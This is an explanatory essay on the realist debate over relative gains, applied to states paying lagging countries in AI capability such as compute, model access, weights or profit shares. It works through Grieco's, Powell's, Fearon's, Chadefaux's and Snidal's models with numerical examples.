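# Relative-gains worries when lagging states are paid in AI capability

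## What does it mean to pay a lagging state in AI capability?

A side payment is something of value that one party to an agreement gives another so that it will join or comply. Governments have long used aid, trade concessions and weapons as side payments. A state could also pay in artificial intelligence (AI) capability, by providing computing power, the use of an advanced model or the expertise to build one. The leader is the state that is ahead in AI and pays, and the laggard is the state that is behind and receives the payment. These terms are relative, so Germany is a laggard compared with the United States but a leader compared with a country that has no large data centres.

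Compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, is the easiest part of the gap to measure. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. Few states can keep up alone with the rising cost of hardware, which the paper projects will reach about $20 billion for one leading training cluster by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025.

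A leader may want the states behind it to enter a joint project, an AI development effort that several states fund, govern or draw benefits from together. It may also want them to impose safety rules on their own developers. The largest request is that a state give up its own programme to build frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. Each of these has a downside for the lagging state. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a state with a less advanced AI sector may evade an international agreement, or never sign it, if it fears that signing will hold back its own industry.

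The leader also needs these states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the supply chain for advanced chips runs through companies in countries allied with the United States: ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines, firms in Japan and South Korea, and above all the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan. If the United States shut these allies out, they could use those resources for their own project, though Belfield thinks they would much prefer to join an American one. A treaty can also give a single state bargaining power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible treaty whose restrictions end only when the signatories set up one global AI project. If the treaty names a state that must take part, that state gains considerable influence over how long the restrictions last.

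States already offer access to AI in diplomacy. In June 2026 the G7 governments discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that as the G7 summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a global AI cooperation organisation, while China offered cheap or free models. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts this kind of body, which is open to any sovereign state, with clubs of like-minded democracies that stay small to stay cohesive.

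A recipient may have little control over its access to AI, because the supplier's government can order a private company to cut it off. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) recount an example from the same month. The American company Anthropic extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, though it later lifted the order.

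### Absolute gains, relative gains and the balance of power

A state's absolute gain from an agreement is how much better off it is than it would be without the agreement. Its relative gain is how much more or less it gains than another state. Suppose one could score AI capability, and without a deal the leader would score 100 and the laggard 40. With a deal, the leader would score 110 and the laggard 60. The leader's absolute gain would be 10 and the laggard's 20. The laggard's relative gain would therefore be 10, and the gap between them would be 50 instead of 60.

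The result depends heavily on what would have happened without the deal. If the laggard could have reached 55 by buying chips on the open market, it gains only 5 from the deal, and the relative gain goes to the leader. Two governments may therefore disagree about whom the same terms favour, because they have different forecasts of what would happen without the deal. Dennis and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they warn that sharing may be redundant if markets would spread the benefits of AI quickly anyway.

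Whether a leading state should mind a smaller gap depends on what the score measures. A smaller gap in crop yields or the accuracy of cancer screening threatens nobody, but if the score measures the ability to break into another country's military networks, the payment has shifted the balance of power, meaning states' relative ability to coerce or defeat one another. Realist scholars of international relations argue that states do mind such shifts and will sometimes refuse a profitable deal for that reason.

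### Three families of payment

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Much of their discussion concerns poorer countries, but their classification of benefit sharing also works for strategic bargains. It follows the stages of the industry, from a model's inputs to the model itself and then the money it earns.

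The first option is to give the lagging state development resources: compute, skilled people, data, and information about how developers train their models. That information is a large part of know-how, which is the methods, data recipes and expertise needed to build a model. A group of states could pool compute and allot time on it, much as countries share the particle accelerators at CERN, the European laboratory. Governments could also subsidise chips or cloud computing for chosen users. Dennis and colleagues doubt that leading states, which are trying to accumulate chips themselves, will often buy them outright for other states.

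They also point out that these resources depend on one another. A country can make only limited use of chips without engineers who can run them, or of published training methods without chips. So the leader can learn little from a shipment's price about what effect it will have. The same thousand processors might sit half idle in one country but be the one thing missing in another that already has the people and the data.

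The second family is access to finished systems. A recipient might get an ordinary application, or access through an application programming interface (API), which lets its own software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's machines. It might also get the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which let the holder run and alter it. Dennis and colleagues group these together because each spares the recipient the cost of developing a model from scratch. But weights affect the balance of power very differently from the other two, because a state that holds them no longer needs the provider's permission to use the model.

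Subsidies and lower prices also count as payment in AI capability. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, and a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest countries. Governments have so far spent little to make AI more affordable there. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million for AI technologies between January 2020 and September 2023.

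The third family is financial proceeds, which could be a share of AI companies' profits, shares in the companies, tax revenue, or payments from a common fund. Money is flexible, and Dennis and colleagues think recipients may prefer it to goods or services of the same value. A cautious leading state may find that flexibility less attractive, because the recipient could spend the money on AI chips instead of clinics.

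*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) divides the field differently, into three pillars. Two of them, redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills, largely overlap with the earlier division. The third is preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, so the framework's definition of sharing includes a limit on what states share.

### What the leader hopes to buy

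Some people favour sharing for reasons of fairness or development. Dennis and colleagues treat the geopolitical reasons separately and give four.

One reason to give a lagging state AI capability is to win its support for safety standards. A leading state can make access conditional on following common rules, which gives governments that would otherwise stay outside a reason to join. This approach has been compared with Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain the military risk.

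Another reason to pay a laggard is to slow a race. States that compete to build a powerful system first may take more risk than is good for anyone, partly because losing looks so bad. If the leader credibly promises the loser a share of the winnings, losing becomes more bearable, and a laggard may do better by investing less and collecting its share. Dennis and colleagues warn, based on formal models of such races, that sharing technology may draw in a state that might otherwise sit out the race because it is far behind. The form of the payment therefore matters as well as its size, because a transfer of technology raises the laggard's chance of winning, while a share of future profits only makes losing more bearable.

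A third motive is collective security, where the leader benefits when the recipient is better protected. AI tools for cyber defence could stop attacks that would otherwise spread across borders. Dennis and colleagues cite a precedent between rivals: the United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

The last is partnership, in which leaders can trade AI benefits for diplomatic support or for help in keeping key technologies from a competitor. American controls on chip exports to China, for instance, need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

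These purposes call for different recipients. A leader building a coalition pays its friends and usually welcomes their becoming stronger, while a leader trying to end a race has to pay whoever is capable of racing, which may be its main military rival. Dennis and colleagues accept that a dominant United States might offer competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them, but expect these programmes to face greater political and security obstacles.

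### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

The three families describe what changes hands. A second distinction separates payments that make the recipient richer from those that make it stronger. Benefit-sharing passes on gains from AI without much altering the relative power of giver and recipient, as with development aid, new medicines, and monitored use of a model under limits that the provider sets. Power-sharing changes their relative power by giving the recipient things such as the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the leader develops and deploys its systems.

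A leading state might consider sharing power because benefits alone may not be enough to win a lagging state's agreement. Suppose the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China would give up a possible source of military strength, perhaps in return for only promises of money or access, which the United States could later break while keeping the technology to itself. China would therefore have reason to ask for something that improves its own position and that the United States could not easily take back.

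The line between benefits and power is blurred. Money is the standard example of a benefit, but a very large, irrevocable transfer of money begins to look like a transfer of power. A committee seat may be a courtesy, or it may carry a vote that decides what the leader builds. The recipient also matters. Under the same contract, supervised use of a capable model could help a small ally run its tax office and help a large rival design weapons.

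### Joint projects that would have to divide access

The question is most concrete in joint projects, because their founders must write down who gets what. The most detailed scheme is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought models its scheme on Intelsat, the body through which states jointly ran communications satellites, and offers the specifics as a tentative best guess.

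Members would receive equity and would ban frontier training outside the project. Member states would also have votes, with the United States holding 52 per cent, enough to settle most questions by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. States that stayed outside but stopped training frontier models would get cheap, restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and some of the equity. The plan thus shares benefits with outsiders and some power with the founders, each of which would hold a piece of the encrypted weights and a switch that could shut down the project's data centres.

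Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Members would get access to advanced chips and the resulting AI systems, possibly in tiers like those of the Joint Strike Fighter programme. A country's tier in that programme reflects its financial contribution, how much technology it receives and its place in the queue for aircraft. The United States would consult the other members and make the final decisions.

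Abecassis and colleagues propose a project that excludes both superpowers. It would unite what they call AI bridge powers, countries with real strengths in AI but too small to stay at the frontier alone. It would guarantee members cheap access to the models they build together, perhaps in proportion to what each contributes. Abecassis and colleagues say the project would also strengthen members' military capabilities.

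On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a project of this general type, the European Future AI Initiative, with the European Commission. It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French presidency. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, as reported in Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 and is meant to make its members less reliant on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. These seven states are close allies and are unlikely to fear one member gaining more than the others, but that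 fear could arise in a project that included the United States and China.

A leader that wants a serious competitor to hold back therefore faces a dilemma. A state with good prospects of its own may not give them up for money and supervised use of an older model. It may well sign in exchange for chips, model weights or know-how, but it may then use them to overtake or threaten the leader.

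## Why would a state refuse a deal that leaves it better off?

Two parties normally trade whenever both come out ahead. Realists argue that a leading state may refuse such a deal because states, unlike shoppers and shopkeepers, have no authority above them to enforce their contracts or to stop one from attacking another. Under this condition, which realists call anarchy, a partner that grows richer may also grow more dangerous.

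Kenneth Waltz gave this argument its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wrote that when insecure states see a chance of joint profit, they must ask who will gain more, not just whether both will gain. He added that even large gains on both sides will not produce cooperation while each side fears what the other will do with its new capabilities.

Members of a rival school, neoliberal institutionalism, accepted that anarchy makes cooperation hard but were more hopeful about it. They argued that states deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, notes that a state may leave another's spy satellites alone because it expects retaliation against its own. The threat of retaliation deters cheating, but it doesn't stop a partner who keeps every term of an agreement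 from coming out of it stronger.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco gave the realist reply in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), where he argued that the neoliberals had misread what realists mean by anarchy. On his account, states are "defensive positionalists", whose main aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. A state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or limit its part in it if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when that means giving up large absolute gains.

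### Grieco's formula and the point of refusal

Grieco expressed the idea as a formula for the utility, or value, that a state puts on a deal:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is zero, only the state's own gain counts. If k is positive and the partner gains more, the deal's value to the state falls by k for every unit of the gap. If the partner gains less, the term in brackets is negative and the gap raises the deal's value.

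The state refuses when U falls below zero. Setting U to zero gives V = k(W − V), so a state whose partner gains more reaches the point of refusal at

k = V/(W − V)

The state signs if its k is below this threshold and refuses if its k is above it. Only the ratio of the two gains matters, so doubling both V and W leaves the threshold unchanged. The threshold is 2 if the partner gains one and a half times as much as the state, 1 if it gains twice as much, and 0.5 if it gains three times as much.

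In the earlier example, the leader gains 10 and the laggard 20, so the leader refuses if k, its sensitivity to the gap in gains, is above 1. But if the laggard could have gained most of its 20 without the deal, the deal itself adds less for the laggard than for the leader, and the leader signs whatever its k.

In *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), Robert Lieshout found that Grieco's formula does not match the claim it was meant to express. In his example, a state expects to gain 25 units from a deal and its partner 60. By Grieco's verbal claim, the state should refuse because its partner gains more. But with a k of 0.7, U = 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state signs. It would refuse only if k were above 25/35, or about 0.71.

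The mismatch grows as the gap shrinks. If the partner gained 26 instead of 60, a state gaining 25 would refuse only if its k were above 25. Lieshout counts this against the formula, but it seems to count at least as much against the verbal claim, because a state that gave up 25 units to deny its partner 26 would be behaving very oddly.

The formula's bigger weakness is that it does not fix the value of k. Grieco held that k stays above zero even between allies, but anyone who chooses k after seeing a state's decision can make the formula fit any decision. To predict whether a leader will give a lagging state AI capability as part of a deal, one needs an independent reason to expect the leader's k to be high or low.

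### Counting the cost of having no deal

Lieshout's other objection is that Grieco leaves out the status quo, meaning what the state can expect if it does not cooperate. A state may hate that an ally will profit far more than it does from fighting a common enemy, but it will still form the alliance if the enemy would otherwise destroy it. A state may also refuse a deal from which it expects to gain more than its partner, because it prefers its present position to anything on offer.

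Measuring V from the no-deal outcome rather than from today's position partly answers this objection. Suppose the state in Lieshout's example would lose 30 units if the talks failed. Its true gain from signing is then 25 + 30 = 55. If its partner would lose nothing from failure and so still gains 60, the gap is 5, and the point of refusal rises from about 0.71 to 55/5, or 11. Only a state with an extreme dislike of gaps would now refuse the same deal.

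If the leading state in AI refuses a deal, the race might continue with both sides cutting corners on safety, or the laggard might catch up by itself within a few years. In either case, the leader cannot keep today's lead by refusing, so comparing the deal with that lead makes the deal look worse than it is.

Lieshout also offers a replacement for Grieco's formula. In it, a state gives a weight λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, to its own gain and the remaining weight to the difference between its gain and its partner's. Leaving aside Lieshout's treatment of probability and time, this comes to

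U = λV + (1 − λ)(V − W)

Algebraically, this rule leads a state to the same decisions as Grieco's with k = (1 − λ)/λ. A λ of a half corresponds to a k of 1, and a λ close to 1 to a k close to zero. Lieshout adds an account of what determines the weight. In this account, states mind gaps less when one is much stronger than the other, when they are far apart geographically or politically, and when they can predict each other's behaviour. As two states approach equality, each is more likely to see any gain in the other's capabilities as a threat.

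If Lieshout is right, a leader can compensate distant and much weaker states with AI capability with little anxiety, and will find it hardest to compensate a close rival. But a close rival's restraint is also the most valuable in a race. Lieshout argues from realist assumptions and cites the political scientist Kenneth Organski's historical judgement that periods of balance had been periods of war. This is a reason to expect a high k between close rivals, but it is not a measurement of k.

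### Powell's model: the same goals under different constraints

Grieco's formula treats a dislike of gaps as one of a state's preferences. Robert Powell, another American political scientist, thought this was a mistake. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) builds a simple game-theoretic model in which states care only about their own absolute gains, and varies the constraints they face. If states would lose little enough by fighting for force to be a real option, a state that has gained more can use its advantage to take something from its partner. The partner foresees this and refuses to cooperate. The same states cooperate when they would lose too much by fighting, because the advantage then has no military use.

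In a made-up example, two states each hold 50 units of territory. Either can start a war with even odds, and the winner takes all 100 units. A proposed deal would give the leader a profit of 3 but raise the laggard's chance of winning to 60 per cent.

Suppose each side would lose 5 units by fighting a war. After the deal, the laggard could expect 60 − 5 = 55 units from attacking, which is more than the 50 it holds. To keep the peace, the leader would have to hand over 5 units of territory. Since it gains only 3 from the deal, it would end up 2 units worse off, so it refuses. If each side would instead lose 15 units, the laggard could expect only 45 from attacking and would have no reason to do so. The leader would keep both its territory and its gain of 3, so it accepts the deal.

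In both cases, the leader wants as much as possible for itself. It refuses the first deal because the gap would make it lose 5 units, though an observer might conclude that it was obsessed with its rival's gains.

Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, draws a comparison with economics. Economists assume that a monopoly and a firm with many competitors both want profit, and they explain the firms' different behavior by the markets they face. Miller argues that the two schools of international relations spent years disputing which preferences to assume, which no evidence could settle. Treating a concern for relative gains as an outcome to explain lets researchers ask when states have it and how strongly.

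Miller also points out a limit to the argument from repeated dealings. It usually rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. In Miller's version, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. Over three rounds they lose 3 each by cooperating and 15 each by defecting, so they have good reason to build trust. But this assumes that the second and third rounds take place. If one player can use an advantage from the first round to eliminate the other, the threat of later punishment won't deter it.

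In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to gaps. In AI, a leader might worry about gaps even without the prospect of war, because a laggard that caught up might win export markets from it, set technical standards, or need its protection less. Each of these is an expected loss to the leader, so Powell's method can include them if the model gives states ways other than war to use an advantage. The method would have more trouble with a government that minded a rival's success for its own sake.

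The difference between Grieco and Powell matters a great deal for side payments. If a leading state simply dislikes gaps, it will object to any payment that helps the lagging state more than itself, even medicines. If it fears what the lagging state could later do to it, its objection should depend on how useful the payment would be in a conflict and how damaging that conflict would be.

### Payments that change the next bargain

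A transfer of AI capability can hurt the leader even if the laggard never attacks. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars of international relations came to see war as a failure of bargaining. Because war is destructive, there is always some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. What each side can demand in that agreement depends on how well it would do in a war. If a laggard becomes more likely to win, it can demand more in every later negotiation, and the two sides may settle peacefully on terms that are worse for the leader.

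Two rival states cannot both increase their chance of winning. If one state's chance rises from 40 to 45 per cent, the other's falls from 60 to 55. Miller extends this to any good important enough to fight over, and holds that all gains in dividing such a good are relative. This describes the military side of an AI deal well, but not the whole deal, because both states can also gain by avoiding an accident or a wasteful race.

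James Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states dividing a territory over many rounds. In each round, one state announces a division, and the other accepts it or fights. Each side's odds of winning a war depend on how much territory it held in the previous round, so a state that gives up land now bargains from a weaker position in the next round.

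Fearon shows that a threatened state will give up territory piece by piece rather than fight at once to prevent the losses, provided that the territory is divisible, neither state likes gambling with it, and a small change in holdings makes only a small change in the odds of winning a war. Each time, the stronger bargainer asks for just enough to leave the other indifferent between yielding and fighting.

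In the simplest case, a state's share of the territory equals its chance of winning a war. It can then take c(1 − δ)² of the territory in each round, where c is what a war would cost its opponent and δ is the discount factor, the value today of a benefit of 1 in the next period. If δ is 0.9 and a war would cost the opponent as much as losing the whole territory for one period, the state takes 1 per cent of the territory in each round. Starting from an equal division, it takes everything in fifty rounds, and its opponent would not have done better by fighting in any of them.

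Fearon finds that when extra territory has little effect on the odds of winning a war, the two sides reach a stable division and the demands stop, but when it has a large effect, the state that starts out smaller loses nearly everything.

A different problem arises when a small transfer causes a sudden jump in strength. Fearon's example is a mountain range or river between two states, where an attacker gains a great advantage from its first foothold on the far side. No concession is then small enough to be safe, and war can follow. Some AI payments may also be hard to divide into small steps. A leader can deliver chips in instalments and stop if it gets worried, but it cannot usefully deliver half of a model's weights.

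### A small loss that never ends

A leading state deciding whether to make a side payment is usually in a better position than the threatened state in Fearon's model, because nobody is demanding the payment under threat of force. It can refuse and keep its bargaining position, at least for a time. It therefore has to weigh what it gains from the deal now against what it will lose later to a stronger laggard.

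Take an illustration in which the deal is worth a one-time gain of 0.10 to the leader. The payment also strengthens the laggard, which then gets slightly better terms in every later negotiation. This costs the leader 0.02 per period, starting in the next period and never ending. In present value, the loss is

0.02 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.02 × δ/(1 − δ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader would give up 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 to gain 0.10, so it refuses. With a discount factor of 0.8, it would give up only 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, so it accepts. The leader breaks even at a discount factor of five-sixths, or about 0.83.

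The leader's loss in any one period is only a fifth of its gain, so whether it accepts the deal depends almost entirely on how long the loss lasts and how much it cares about the future. Suppose the laggard's advantage wore off, perhaps because the chips it received became obsolete. With a discount factor of 0.9, seven periods of losses are worth about 0.094 today and eight are worth about 0.102. The gain is 0.1, so the leader would accept if the advantage lasted seven periods and refuse if it lasted eight.

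Uncertainty can also change the decision. If the leader thinks there is only an even chance that the payment will strengthen the laggard in this way, its expected loss at a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.09, and it accepts the deal. The laggard probably knows better than the leader how it will use the payment, but the leader cannot simply ask, because the laggard has reason to make its plans sound harmless. Powell (2006) lists this kind of problem, in which a party has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, as one of the two main causes of failed bargaining.

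In this example, it is the patient leader that refuses the deal. This also runs against a common belief, held by neoliberal writers, that states which care about the future cooperate more easily because they don't want to lose later benefits by cheating today.

In a 1998 article, Fearon concludes that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but can make them harder to reach. States must agree on one version of a treaty before they can enforce it, and there are usually many versions that both sides would prefer to no treaty. The longer the agreement will last, the more a better share is worth, and the more reason each side has to hold out for it.

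A refusal is therefore weak evidence of a worry about relative gains. A leader that complains about how much the laggard would receive may be afraid of the laggard, or it may just be bargaining for more. Its next request is one clue. A leader that is bargaining asks for more for itself, while one that is afraid may ask for changes that bring it no direct benefit, such as a smaller payment or one with less military use.

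### The commitment problem

The laggard could offer to make up the leader's loss. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, the leader needs another 0.08 in present value to break even. The laggard could pay this at once or spread it out at a little under 0.009 per period.

If the laggard has little to offer now, it has to deliver its side of the deal over time, and the leader has to trust it to continue. But the deal makes the laggard stronger, so in a few years it may be able to stop delivering with little consequence. Scholars call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the means and motive to break it.

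The standard example is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before it grows too strong. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a case where neither side wants the war. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise won't bind the rising state once it is dominant.

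The rising state may not have enough to compensate the declining state in advance. A simplified version of the two-period model in Chadefaux (2011), *Bargaining over power*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Two states divide a territory worth 1 in each period. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner keeps the territory for good. The declining state's probability of winning a war is 0.8 today but falls to 0.2 in the next period.

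The declining state expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 from fighting now. If it waits, it can receive at most the whole territory today, worth 1. In the next period, a war would bring it only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the rising state needs to offer it no more than that. Waiting therefore gives the declining state at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is less than 1.5, so it fights.

Yet both states would do better than by fighting if the declining state kept 80 per cent of the territory in both periods, which would give it 1.6 and the rising state 0.4. The rising state cannot credibly promise to accept this division, because it could take much more in the second period. In this example, peace holds if the declining state's chance of winning stays at or above 0.6. More generally, the states can reach a bargain only if the decline is slow or modest.

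Powell's 2006 article shows that the same mechanism links three situations that scholars had often treated separately. In each, a large and rapid shift in power can prevent an agreement that would benefit both sides. The first is preventive war. The second is a crisis in which whoever strikes first has an advantage, so a state that waits gives that advantage to its opponent. The third is bargaining over things that change future bargaining power, which includes payments in AI capability.

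In an AI deal, the leader partly controls the shift in power, because its own payment would cause it. It can prevent the shift by declining to pay rather than by attacking, so the commitment problem will probably result in no treaty. If the laggard is rising quickly anyway, refusing only delays the shift, and the leader may do better to pay in exchange for limits on how far the laggard goes. The laggard also has doubts about the deal, because the leader may stop paying once the laggard has given up its programme.

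### When the rising state can limit its own power

Chadefaux argues mainly that the usual account of the commitment problem leaves out an obvious way around it. If the declining state fears what the rising state will be able to do, the rising state can give up some of that ability now. It then doesn't need to make promises about its future behaviour, because it will be too weak to demand much more.

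In the formal version, the states bargain over both territory and the resources that determine who would win a war. Chadefaux proves that war never occurs in this case, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The proof assumes that both sides know all the relevant facts, that they can divide military resources as finely as they like, and that a state loses only bargaining power when it gives these resources up.

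States have sometimes agreed or chosen to limit their own navies. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a British attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets. The United States had announced that it would build a navy "second to none" and had the economic strength to do it. The treaty required the destruction of fifteen existing ships and eleven unfinished ones.

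States have also restored a balance by compensating each other with power. After Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769, Austria feared the growth of Russian strength on its eastern border. Russia compensated Austria through the partition of Poland in 1772, in which both took territory from Poland. This side payment worked because it strengthened the recipient.

The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 is closer to a joint project in AI. France and Germany put two industries essential to war under a common High Authority, which could inspect and fine them. It could not physically force a member to obey, but its monitoring would give early warning of a violation, so Germany could grow its economy without frightening France as much as before.

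Chadefaux suggests that such bargains are more common than they look, because states often hold back quietly when they expect a hostile reaction, and no treaty records it. That may be true, but it is hard to test because a lack of recorded cases would count as support. Chadefaux also gives several reasons the method can fail, most of which apply to AI.

Some capabilities cannot be divided into small steps. A state's first nuclear weapon, for example, changes its position all at once, and there is no intermediate stage between having one and not having one. With capabilities like this, a rising state must give up either too little to reassure its rival or so much that it has reason to fear the rival instead.

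Other sources of power are useful for both wealth and war. If a state can limit its military power only by limiting its economy, it must give up a lot of wealth to reassure others. Chadefaux notes that China might not be willing to slow its growth to calm its neighbours. The same could be true of a laggard that uses the same data centres for its hospitals, factories and army. In these cases, whether the two sides can settle also depends on how much each values the future. When they value it equally, Fearon's result holds and they can settle through gradual concessions. But a rising state that cares little about the future will not give up much today, and a declining state that cares a lot about it may fight.

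A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also becomes weaker against all its others. China, for instance, would have to consider India as well as the United States before accepting a cap on its computing power. Domestic politics is another obstacle. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty. Right-wing politicians and the army saw the new agreement as a betrayal, and there was an attempt on his life that year. Leaders also cannot promise that the next government will respect a deal they sign.

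Knowledge raises a particular difficulty, because a state cannot hand it back. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems to. Knowledge adds to power mainly in combination with material resources, so a state can offset what it knows by reducing what it owns. Chadefaux suggests a formula in which power depends on material capabilities M and immaterial ones I:

power = M^a × I^(1 − a)

If the two count equally, so that a is a half, a laggard whose know-how has doubled can keep its power unchanged by halving its material resources. In AI that could mean accepting a limit on compute in return for training methods. Both sides would need to know roughly how many chips the know-how is worth, and that changes whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train a model. If the agreement broke down, the laggard could also start buying chips again and would still have the methods, since the leader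 could not take them back.

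## When do unequal gains stop mattering, and do states act on them?

The arguments so far involve only two states. A real leader also has to consider third states, and if it refuses a profitable deal with one laggard, it gives up a chance to pull ahead of all the others. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that a concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, as realists claim, but matters much less once more than two states compete.

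### More states, smaller worry

A simple version of the argument has n states that all matter equally to one another. Two of them consider a deal. The state making the decision would gain a, its partner would gain b, and everyone else would gain nothing. The state gives a weight r, between 0 and 1, to how its gain compares with the average gain of the other states, and the remaining weight to its own gain. Only one of the other n − 1 states gains anything, so their average gain is b/(n − 1), and the deal is worth

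(1 − r)a + r(a − b/(n − 1)) = a − r × b/(n − 1)

The state therefore accepts when

a > r × b/(n − 1)

Suppose a state would gain 1 and its partner 3. With two states in the world, the condition is 1 > 3r, so the state refuses if r is above a third. This matches the threshold of k = 0.5 in Grieco's formula. With five states, the condition is 1 > 0.75r, which holds for every possible r, so even a state that cared only about its relative position would sign.

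Suppose two of five states sign a deal that gives one of them 1 unit and the other 3. The first state falls 2 units behind its partner but moves 1 unit ahead of each of the three states outside the deal, so on average it gains ground. With n states, one that cares only about its position will accept any deal in which its partner gains less than n − 1 times as much as it does.

Snidal also found that the effect of relative-gains worries depends on the incentives states start with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to cheat even if it cares only about its own gain, but many agreements are not like that. For example, two governments might promise to run safety checks on their most capable models. If both run the checks, each gains 4. If both skip them, each gains 2. If only one skips them, it gains 3 and the other gains nothing. A government that cares only about its own gain will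 run the checks as long as the other does, since 4 is more than 3.

Suppose each government gives its relative gain a weight of 0.5. With only two states, running the checks alongside an honest partner is worth 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, while cheating is worth 3. Cheating is also the better choice if the partner cheats, so the concern for relative gains has turned a fairly easy agreement into a prisoner's dilemma. With five states, honesty is worth 4 − 0.5 × 4/4 = 3.5, and the agreement holds.

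How much unequal gains in AI matter depends heavily on n, the number of states that count. More than 190 states could receive a payment in AI capability, but a leader worried about losing a war or a technological race is probably thinking of only a few of them. Snidal accepted that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate the system.

### Rivals that count for more than others

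In the 1993 exchange with colleagues, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. One assumption is that every other state counts equally, but the United States in 1960 did not worry as much about Sweden as about the Soviet Union.

If the partner gets 60 per cent of the weight and the other three states share the rest, the condition in the earlier example becomes 1 > r × 0.6 × 3, or 1 > 1.8r. Agreement is no longer guaranteed, because the state now refuses once r exceeds about 0.56. That threshold is still higher than the 0.33 in a world of two states.

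Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as states are added, with or without the assumptions Grieco disliked. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the tone of the debate suggests, because the worry depends on how much weight a state puts on its partner. Adding another state reduces the worry only to the extent that it shifts some of that weight away from the partner.

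The shares of world compute that Abecassis and colleagues report give a rough idea of these weights in AI. If the American government weighted other states by their share of the compute outside the United States, China would get 60 per cent and the European Union 20 per cent. With the same gains of 1 and 3, it would accept the deal with the European Union at any r but refuse the one with China at an r above 0.56. Compute is only a stand-in, because a government also considers whether the other state is likely to use its strength against it, which would raise China's weight and lower Europe's.

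Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenges Snidal's result on different grounds, arguing that states compare percentage gains. In the earlier example of a leader at 100 and a laggard at 40, the laggard gained twice as much as the leader in points but five times as much in percentage terms. Because a laggard starts from a lower base, a leader that compares percentages will find almost any payment more worrying than it would if it compared points.

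Mosher also points out that the number of states usually rises because one of them breaks up. If an outsider with 40 per cent of the weight splits into four countries, there are three more states, but the partner still has its 60 per cent. When states multiply this way, relative-gains worries can keep blocking cooperation. In AI, the more relevant change may be a country building up its own chips and laboratories, which does give the leader a new competitor.

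Snidal's result is harder to apply to joint projects, because his model has two states cooperating while the rest do not take part. *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project description in the European Union's CORDIS database, reports that his result fails for public goods when many states cooperate and care about both absolute and relative gains. A public good is something nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as a lower risk of a global AI accident.

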